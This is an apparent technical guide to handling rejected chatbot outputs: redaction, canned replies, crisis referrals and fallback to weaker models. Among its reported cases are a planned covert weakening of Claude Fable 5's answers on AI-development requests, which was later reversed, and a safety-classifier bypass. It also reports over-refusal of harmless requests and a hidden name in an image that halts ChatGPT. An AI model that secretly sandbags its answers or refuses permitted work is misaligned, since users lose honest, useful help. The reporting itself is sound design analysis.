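False details worked best on average, but they required a list of true facts about each speaker, which the shop wouldn't have. Some models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. The trained model doesn't need such a list when it redacts, because it learned from records of earlier attacks which passages gave people away. It hasn't been tested on new groups of people or against new attackers.

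Another approach is to attack each text before releasing it. One model tries to infer facts about the person, the program edits the text to prevent this, and the cycle repeats. When Krčo and colleagues gave such a system all fifteen attributes to protect, their attacker identified only 2 per cent of people from plainly written texts, compared with 44 per cent when they gave the system only five, chosen at random. So the method works well if the designer can list in advance everything that might identify someone, which is hard to do for free text.

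### When the redaction gives something away

The typed tag {DIAGNOSIS} reveals to every reader that the person has a diagnosis. A plain `<REDACTED>` reveals less, and deleting the text without leaving a visible gap may reveal nothing, but a reader who can compare several outputs can still learn something from either.

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and some systems filter these out. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact copy, but models still produced near-copies with small changes in spelling, punctuation or wording. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a filter can itself leak information. If a system blocks only text that appears in its training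 data, each block confirms that the text is there. In some cases this exposed secrets that the model had never memorized and so could not have revealed on its own.

The shop could make the same mistake by redacting only the numbers in its staff directory. A customer could then ask the assistant to repeat a list of phone numbers and learn that the missing ones belong to staff. If the shop instead redacts every phone number except its public service line, the reply looks the same whether a guess is right or wrong. Losing some harmless numbers this way is a small drawback.

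### When to withhold the whole output

Redaction works when the harm is confined to a span that the rest of the text doesn't need. It wouldn't fix the advice to pour an acidic cleaner down the drain after bleach, because deleting the product's name would still leave an instruction to add something, and the customer might choose an acid herself. In Bedrock, AWS offers masking only for sensitive information.

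A language model can remove passages that pattern matching would miss, but it needs clear instructions. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a model inspected finished answers and deleted sensitive connections between facts, but could not add or rewrite anything. When told explicitly what each answer was allowed to disclose, the model reduced disclosures, and the share of successful answers on tasks with a privacy requirement rose from 21.4 to 54.8 per cent. Most of that gain came from deleting unrelated details, which the requirement also forbade. Refusals increased on tasks that tested content.

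Sometimes the program can find the offending span but cannot safely edit it. LiteLLM can mask personal data in a chat message, but it cannot rewrite the text of an attached document. If a policy would mask something in a document, LiteLLM blocks the entire request. The user then gets no answer, but otherwise LiteLLM would pass on the document with the personal data still in it. The shop would face the same choice if its model produced a finished file, such as a PDF invoice, that its own code could not edit and check again. A streamed reply raises a similar problem, since the customer may read the number before the program can mask it.

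LiteLLM also blocks any tool call that a policy would mask, because rewriting the arguments can leave invalid JSON. Even a valid edit could make the call useless. For example, a refund addressed to {NAME} can't reach anyone. If Bedrock's list of personal details is cut short, LiteLLM blocks the request instead of masking only the details listed, because the missing part may contain others.

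## Replacing the output with a canned response

If a system has to withhold a whole output, it can send a canned response instead. A shop, for example, can write "Please call our service line" once, have a colleague review it, and send it whenever there is no better reply. No model generates the message when it is sent, so the message needs no output check and the shop can send it even when the model vendor's server is down.

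Canned responses mostly hurt customers with harmless questions. In the mixed traffic described earlier, sending one after every first rejection would deprive 29 customers in 1,000 of a good answer while sparing 17 others a bad one.

A harmless canned response can also be wrong for the person who receives it. A customer who has already mixed bleach with an acid needs to leave the room, but won't learn that from "Please call our service line."

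### A poor message and a better one

Suppose the check has rejected all three answers to the drain question. A poor message would be:

```
Your request violates our safety policy. Please try again.
```

The customer did nothing wrong, because the rejected text was the model's. If the check raised a false alarm, nobody did. She also doesn't know what to change, so she will probably send the same question again and get the same message. This is better:

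```
Our assistant couldn't answer your question about the drain.

Please don't pour anything else into it for now. If you have already mixed products, leave the room, get fresh air and call poison control.

For help with the drain, choose "Talk to a person" or call our
service line, 8 am to 8 pm. Your reference is 4471.
```

The first sentence is true whether or not the rejected answers were dangerous. The second paragraph is fixed text that the shop wrote for questions about drains, so the program has to recognize the topic before using that text. If it can't, it should send a general version without that paragraph, since advice about poison control would alarm a customer asking about a parcel.

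*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts the parts of a refusal into types that are useful for reviewing a draft. A negative stance presents the request itself as wrong, and "Violates our safety policy" comes close to this. A statement of principle is a general moral remark that doesn't fit the particular question. A canned response should avoid both. An executed alternative gives other useful information in the same reply, as the warning about mixed products does.

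### Giving a reason and a next step

Giving a reason helps an honest user ask a narrower question, but it can also help an attacker get around the check. OpenAI uses a vague notice, "This content can't be shown", for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model with extra checks on some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Some older versions use a more specific notice about multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk, but it sounds like an accusation. The shop could compromise by naming the subject, "your question about the drain", without naming the words that triggered the check.

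OpenAI's help page gives more guidance than the notice. It explains that a notice doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. It advises users with a permitted request to narrow it and leave out unnecessary details, but warns that rewording doesn't guarantee an answer. Users who think the block is a mistake can click a thumbs-down button, but this doesn't immediately lift checks on their account. If a harmless request keeps failing, they can send support the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID.

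The shop should put the most useful of these steps in the message itself, because a customer with a blocked drain is unlikely to search for a help page. A reference number also helps, because staff can use it to find the rejected answers in the log.

The right step depends on what failed.

| Failure | Wording | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format after the last retry | "We couldn't load your delivery details." | Open the tracking page |
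| Missing fact | "Your order has no delivery time yet." | Check again tomorrow |
| Safety rejection | "Our assistant couldn't answer this question." | Ask something narrower, or talk to staff |
| Personal data that code can't safely remove | "We can't share the contact details in this answer." | Call the service line |
| Crash of the check | "Our assistant isn't available right now." | Try again in a few minutes |

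"Try again" is good advice only if the cause is temporary, which a false alarm often isn't.

### How people react to refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested several ways of refusing. They recruited 480 people in the United States and had each of them rate eight replies from chatbots. The participants chose topics and received a neutral question, such as a request for classic jokes, along with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance using five strategies:

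- A full answer.
- Partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never mentions that anything is missing.
- A refusal with a reason.
- A redirection, which declines but offers related information.
- A bare refusal, such as "I can't answer that."

The participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. Adding the estimated effect of each strategy to the score for full answers gives these ratings:

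| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by about three quarters of a point over a bare refusal, and perceived transparency by a point and a half. Both kinds of refusal can be canned, so adding a reason is an easy improvement. Partial compliance did much better still, but it needs text that fits the question. The shop could write such text in advance for its most common difficult topics, as it did for drains.

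Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but they define it as a deliberately vague reply that gives the impression of cooperating. Participants rated it the most transparent of the four ways of withholding information, although it is the only one that hides the withholding. A customer who gets a vague answer about drains may be satisfied because she doesn't know the shop left something out. The shop can keep most of the benefit and still be honest by adding a sentence such as "We can't recommend a second product."

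The study is also limited because its questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", looked harmless, so any refusal probably seemed absurd. And participants preferred a full answer even when they imagined a malicious motive. The shop can therefore use satisfaction ratings to choose its wording, but not to decide what to withhold.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. Most groups also saw two or four refusals, given either without a reason or with the explanation that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

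| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for each refusal produced a significant gain when participants saw two refusals, but not when they saw four. Participants who saw four explained refusals read each reason twice, and the repetition may have annoyed them, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

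If the shop replaces about 5 per cent of its first answers with a canned message, the average customer will rarely see it, and including a reason in it should help. But rejections cluster on certain topics, so a customer who keeps asking about drains might get the same message three times in ten minutes. By then the program should offer to connect her to a member of staff instead of sending it again.

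Nahar and colleagues also found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Occasional refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate either. Nobody in the study had to act on a false answer, and people would presumably feel differently after following bad advice. Still, a team that adjusted its fallback path to raise satisfaction scores would tend to release more wrong answers.

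### Safe answers written by the model

A model can also write the partial answer itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the request and then comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. One such model, o3, answered in full when a prompt asked for the electrical details of igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused when a second prompt asked for the same details in a more suspicious tone.

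The newer method scores the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and an alternative. During training, one grader scores each answer's safety *s* and another scores its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering good alternatives. The reward is *h* × *s*.

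These made-up scores for the drain question show how the reward works:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour in an acidic cleaner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Use a plunger, and don't add another product | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Wait a day, then try a different cleaner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The reward discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, because a slightly unsafe answer that is helpful enough can still get a higher reward than a safe one, as the last two rows show.

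To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Human reviewers saw the two answers to each of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on topics related to illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote each one.

| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
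|---|---|---|
| Matched models: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched models: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways. These human comparisons are also more convincing than OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores, which rose by over a point out of four on malicious prompts in the matched pair. The automated grader by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model that refuses less abruptly is almost certain to score higher.

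GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

Even so, reviewers rated about one in ten of the newer models' answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. The prompts were difficult, the reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, and GPT-5 is now an older model, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary traffic today. But it shows why partial answers still have to go through the output check. The shop's staff can read every word of a canned response before any customer does, which they can't do with answers generated on the spot. A canned response also stays the same when the vendor updates the model.

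The shop can use both, keeping the canned response for cases where no partial answer would pass the check. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a compromise in which the model's own reply still refuses openly but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

If the shop trains its own model on old conversations, it should probably leave out the canned responses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on three kinds of examples: one stock refusal sentence followed by a reason, 15 different refusal sentences followed by the same reasons, and the reasons alone. Varying the sentence made the models answer more of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, and training on the reasons alone worked better still.

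### Refusals that became product titles

In January 2024, shoppers noticed strange product names on Amazon. According to Business Insider, one dresser's title began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy." Another title, for what looked like a hose, apologized for being unable to use trademarked brand names. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database include a title containing a model's request for missing input. Tangermann quotes a product description with unfilled blanks such as "[task 1]" in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*. Amazon removed the titles and said it was improving its review systems, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024).

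Business Insider suggested that sellers were using OpenAI's chatbot to write listings without reviewing the results. A title field accepts almost any text, so an apology is as valid as "Brown dresser, three drawers". A search for phrases such as "OpenAI use policy" would have caught the dresser listing, but not the description with blanks.

A canned response can end up in the wrong place in the same way. If the shop's fallback path writes "Please call our service line" into the reply field, the customer will understand it. But a program that turns good replies into help articles may publish it as the answer to a question about drains. The fallback path should therefore signal the event in a separate field and leave the reply empty:

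```
{"outcome": "replaced",
 "cause": "safety_check",
 "message_id": "drain-1",
 "reply": null}
```

The website looks up message "drain-1" and shows it to the customer. Every other program can detect that there is no reply. The new field is called "outcome" because the shop already uses "status" for the parcel.

Programs also have to read the right field to tell whether text was blocked. In an example Bedrock trace from AWS, a violence filter has `detected` set to true and `action` set to "NONE", because the guardrail is only in detect mode. A program that checked only `detected` would treat the text as blocked even though the customer had received it.

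### When ChatGPT broke off at certain names

In late November 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It showed the error "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so users had to open a new one (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). Users soon found other names it would not write, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

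Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica thought this was possibly how the first name filter began. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed that block within days. The other names still triggered the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

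The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating false claims about Hood, but it also blocked every harmless use of his name. It matched names regardless of whom they referred to, so a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's API, so programs built on the same models could still produce the names.

The wording made things worse, because one version of the message was "There was an error generating a response", which sounds like a temporary fault. A user would try again and fail every time. Ending the chat also gave outsiders a way to interrupt other people's work. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could use a forbidden name to keep ChatGPT from processing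 a page.

Users who asked ChatGPT for an explanation didn't get one. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes an exchange after the repair in which ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name. The filter was separate from the model, so the model had no information about why the filter had acted. The shop's assistant will have the same problem if a customer asks why it couldn't answer. The shop can add a short note on the cause to the conversation that the model reads, or answer such questions with another fixed text.

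The people named had no clear way to object either. Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual harassment, complained of OpenAI's "lack of response and transparency". Zittrain said he had never asked for the block. Showing a fixed notice that ChatGPT could not discuss this person, and leaving the chat open, would have been less disruptive. OpenAI would still have needed a way for users and the people named to report a mistake.

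### Messages for people at risk of suicide

Sometimes the person's own message is the reason to send a fixed response. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The shop's assistant is probably not a companion chatbot, but a distressed customer may still confide in it. A fixed message is suitable because staff can check in advance that it gives the right telephone number for the customer's country.

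However, it is unclear how often such a message leads anyone to call. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier findings that when people search online about suicide and see details of a crisis line, only a minority call. They also cite evidence that programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis. One respondent became frustrated because the system "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Sixteen per cent of respondents went to sleep after the conversation, a sign, according to the study, that the immediate danger had eased. Many respondents had turned to AI because they were wary of the human services to which they would be referred.

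Any crisis message therefore has to allow for a person who declines the referral. Nepal and colleagues tested this case in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations on 17 chatbots. Each conversation began with a statement of suicidal thoughts. The scripted user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

Every chatbot recommended help, and in 99.7 per cent of conversations it did so in its first reply. Nearly all of these recommendations named a specific service. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Chatbots that stopped sooner tended to present themselves as the user's support.

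Persistence alone did not make a conversation good. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was almost as persistent, asked in 90.7 per cent. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2 per cent asked what was keeping the user from doing so. Training for laypeople who may meet someone in a suicidal crisis focuses on that question, because the obstacle may be practical, such as a fear of speaking on the phone.

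The replies in this study came from models without the safety layers that consumer products may add, and the simulated user gave no reasons for declining. The study also couldn't measure whether any style of reply kept people safe. Nepal and colleagues say the right amount of persistence is unknown.

In all five product lines with two versions in the test, the newer version persisted less. If a team leaves the referral entirely to the model, the referral may change with the next update, which is a reason to keep the first message fixed. But a program that sent the same text after every reply would be as persistent as Gemini 3.7 Flash and would never ask about safety or about what stood in the way. If it also closed the chat, as the name filter did, it would cut off someone who had just said she wanted to die.

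The shop could send the fixed referral once, keep the chat open and alert a trained member of staff, who can ask those questions. If nobody is available, the model has to continue the conversation, with instructions to ask about the customer's safety and to offer the crisis line again if the danger seems to grow. The message should also tell her that she can keep writing. Crisis checks also raise false alarms, so a customer who wrote that the late parcel was "killing" her should still be able to find out where it is.

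## Passing the request to another model

A system can pass the request to a different model instead of sending a canned response. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began handling some rejected requests this way, using a less capable model than the one the user had chosen.

OpenAI began passing some requests to another model in February for its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic followed on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5's safety classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the classifiers rejected.

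### Why a weaker model can be safer

A retry on the same model can produce another dangerous answer, but a weaker model may be unable to write one as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and that its fallback model can't help as much. People whose harmless questions trigger the check still get an answer, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it launched Fable 5.

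The gain in safety depends on how much less dangerous the second model is on the task. The two may be equally dangerous on the question about the blocked drain, because recommending an acid after bleach takes no special ability. Passing the question on is then no safer than a redraw, and the stricter prompt is a better choice.

Even in cybersecurity, a weaker model can do some of the blocked tasks. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's classifiers and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit the flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. That makes the bypass less worrying, but it also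 means that passing such a task to Opus 4.8 withholds very little.

The second model also needs its own safeguards, and a smaller model isn't necessarily more cautious. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins but also 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 engaged with everything and let every toxin through. These figures are only a rough guide, because refusing to screen a toxin is different from refusing to help make one. Still, a team that picks the cheapest model as its fallback could end up with the least cautious one.

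### One request, step by step

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Fable 5, and a customer asks which cleaner kills norovirus on a worktop. The biology classifier rejects the question. In the June guide by Bricken and colleagues, the procedure is as follows:

1. The shop's program sends the question to Fable 5 with a setting called `fallbacks`, which lists Opus 4.8.
2. The classifier blocks the request. Without the setting, the shop would now receive the stop code "refusal" and usually a category: "cyber", "bio" or "reasoning_extraction". The category can be missing, so the program should act on the stop code alone.
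3. Because the setting is there, Anthropic's server runs the same request on Opus 4.8 within the same call.
4. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. A marker in the content records the switch.
5. If Opus 4.8 also declines, the shop receives a refusal and sends its canned response.

A developer can list up to three models, and the server tries them in order. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes a simpler option, available since the summer. If the developer sets `fallbacks` to "default", Anthropic chooses the second model according to the category of the refusal. For some categories it recommends no model, and the refusal stands.

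Only a rejection by Anthropic's classifiers triggers the switch. If the shop's own check finds a driver's phone number, or Fable 5 is overloaded, the shop has to call another model itself. It also has to recognize refusals that Fable 5 itself writes. Bricken and colleagues write that these have the same stop code as a classifier's block, but another page of Anthropic's documentation lists them as ordinary text, which is how Usman received Haiku 4.5's refusals. The shop should be ready to handle refusals with that stop code and refusals that come as ordinary text.

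A classifier can also stop Fable 5 in the middle of an answer. If the shop is streaming the reply, the text the customer has already seen stays in place and Opus 4.8 continues from there, so the finished reply contains text from both models. If the shop isn't streaming, the server drops the partial answer and Opus 4.8 starts over.

Later questions in the conversation go straight to Opus 4.8, because the rejected question is still in the history. The server keeps this routing for about an hour, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee even that. Once the routing lapses, Fable 5 may answer again, or its classifiers may reject the customer's question a second time.

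If Opus 4.8 is overloaded or the shop has used up its quota for that model, the server doesn't attempt the switch. The shop gets the refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that suggests a model to call directly. The shop's quota for Opus 4.8 therefore has to cover busy days. If the shop sends 1,000 requests a minute and the classifiers reject 5 per cent, it needs quota for 50 a minute on Opus 4.8, plus all later turns of those conversations.

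### Finding out which model answered

A program that looks only for the marker will miss some switches. The June guide states that if a classifier blocks a streamed request before any output, the stream begins with Opus 4.8's answer and contains no fallback event. Anthropic's reference documentation from the same month instead describes a marker at the start of the content and the second model's name in the opening event. The current version of the guide matches the reference documentation. But later turns that go straight to the second model still carry no marker, since no model declined them.

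| What happened | Marker in the content | Usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Block before any output | At the start (none when streaming, in the June guide) | Both models |
| Block in mid-answer | When streaming, where the second model takes over; otherwise at the start | Both models |
| Later turn sent straight to the second model | None | Second model only |

The response's usage record lists every model that ran and the tokens each one used, and it is reliable in all three cases. The model name in the opening event is less reliable, because when a block happens mid-stream, that event has already named Fable 5. A program that reads only the opening event will then attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. The program should also check the final stop code, because the usage record lists the second model even when that model also refused.

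These details matter to anyone who measures a model's quality. If the shop compares customer ratings by the model it requested, Fable 5 will get the credit or blame for some of Opus 4.8's answers. Inspect, the testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, records both the model requested and the model that answered, including on turns without a marker. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, if there is no second model, a refusal typically scores zero, just like a wrong answer. Inspect can raise an error instead, but an agent program that catches every error may keep it from being reported.

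*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of evaluating a model when its requests may be passed to another. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 1,115 of 1,122 items (99.4 per cent). It scored 0.36 per cent for naming the right disease first, but with so many items blocked, the score is not a useful measure of its ability to diagnose. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 scored between 20.9 and 27.7 per cent. Across all its benchmarks, the study logged 1,945 refusals, and the API named Fable 5 as the model in each one. The study took this as evidence that Anthropic's fallback wasn't operating as described. A more likely explanation is that the requests didn't include the fallback setting, which the API needs in order to switch models. If the setting had been on, Opus 4.8 would have given nearly every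 answer, and a careless reader would have mistaken its score for Fable 5's.

### Requests that lack the setting

The setting is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but the API has no such default and no account-wide option, so every request has to include it. Bricken and colleagues warn that programs often build requests in several places. The shop's main chat page may include the setting while the "regenerate answer" button, the code that continues after an order lookup and the error handler each build a request without it. Omitting it from the error handler is especially bad, because the handler resends the requests most likely to need a second model.

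If the shop's assistant hands part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's requests need their own setting for switching models. When one agent switches, the others stay on Fable 5.

Ordinary monitoring won't reveal the missing setting, because a refusal counts as a successful request. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge. The shop should also log which code sent each request, so it can tell where to add the setting.

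### Tool calls cut off by a switch

A block in mid-answer can interrupt a tool call. Suppose the model is about to refund 20 pounds and the stream stops here:

```
{"order": "4471", "amount": 2
```

This text doesn't parse, and automatically adding the missing bracket would result in a refund of 2 pounds. The program must discard the fragment and wait for the second model to make its own call.

When the shop sends the conversation back for the next turn, it should drop the first model's private reasoning and any calls to the shop's own tools that come before the marker. It should keep the text, the marker, and any calls that Anthropic's servers have run, such as a web search, if their results are also there.

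Removing a tool call from the history doesn't undo it. A program that runs each tool as soon as its arguments are complete may already have paid the refund when the classifier stops the answer. The second model then has no record of the payment and may request it again. The shop can avoid this by running its tools only after the whole answer has arrived, and the idempotency key protects against a duplicate refund if that fails.

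### What the false alarms cost

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's classifiers would reject many harmless requests. Beneficial and dangerous biology can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin by setting the classifiers to reject requests that were probably harmless, and it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

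At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This average covers programmers and novelists as well as biologists, so the rate was far higher for some users. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a switch to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of "essentially every session" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that this happened to him in six consecutive sessions in which he had typed only "hello". Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text that Claude Code sends ahead of the user's message.

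His explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* confirms that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. So the shop's customer could trigger a switch by asking about opening hours if the prompt also contained a safety sheet for a disinfectant.

Ordinary questions were affected too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally.

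Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to close the gap that Amazon's researchers had found, and released it on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned after a suspension. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and in its own tests biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly reach Fable 5.

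The 85 per cent figure is the drop in all biology fallbacks, including those on questions that Anthropic wants to block. For example, if 90 of every 100 fallbacks before the update were on harmless questions, and the new classifier still catches the 10 that Anthropic wants to block, then 5 of the remaining 15 are false alarms. False alarms would have fallen by 94 per cent but would still make up a third of fallbacks. The figure also doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more dangerous requests, although Anthropic reports checking that it still generally catches them.

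Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. But those users now get a better second model than they did at launch. The table shows the position in late 2026, based on Anthropic's help page on Fable 5 and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model requested | Second model for cybersecurity | For biology | For building frontier AI models |
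|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

Anthropic accepts Opus 5 as a second model for biology because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to new dangers. For hacking, Anthropic still uses the older Opus 4.8. A model can be weak enough to be safe in one field but too strong in another, and this has to be judged again with each new release. Developers who specify the second model themselves may have less choice, since UK AISI lists Opus 4.8 as the only one the API permits for Fable 5.

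Some false alarms now also cost money. In June, Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for such refusals in biology, distillation and frontier AI development to deter people from probing the safeguards on a large scale, and says these categories have the fewest false alarms. If the classifier rejects a biologist's harmless question, the biologist can therefore pay for both the refusal and the second model's answer.

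### What users are told

Anthropic's apps show a notice when the model switches and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the second model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

A customer of the shop sees none of this, because the shop's program calls the API for her. The shop could add a line such as "Our backup assistant answered this question." Most customers won't care which model was used to answer a question about their parcel, but someone who relies on a long technical answer may want to know so they can check it more carefully.

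Anthropic had planned not to notify users in one area, requests related to frontier AI development. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to these requests. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and argued that it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported a fierce reaction to the hidden restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others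 who tried to do the same.

Howard's objection applies to any restriction on AI research, visible or not. Secrecy caused a separate problem, because a researcher who got a weak answer couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or had been restricted. Critics worried that this would undermine benchmarks. Even a rare restriction can cast doubt on every disappointing answer, including the vast majority it never affected.

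The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests. At first, the checks mostly applied to whole accounts, so a suspicious pattern in a user's past requests could also cause unrelated requests to be rerouted.

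Users noticed that another model was answering before OpenAI's apps told them. On 12 February, a subscriber found that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt "very different", turned on detailed logging and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. The subscriber posted the log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), and later wrote that the switching had returned even though they had completed identity verification. This is one anonymous account, but OpenAI's statements support the main complaint. A message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said OpenAI planned to add notices to all versions of Codex. *Cyber Safety* describes a notice in a test version of the command-line program, with other versions to follow within days. Developers using the API could already see the responding model in their request logs.

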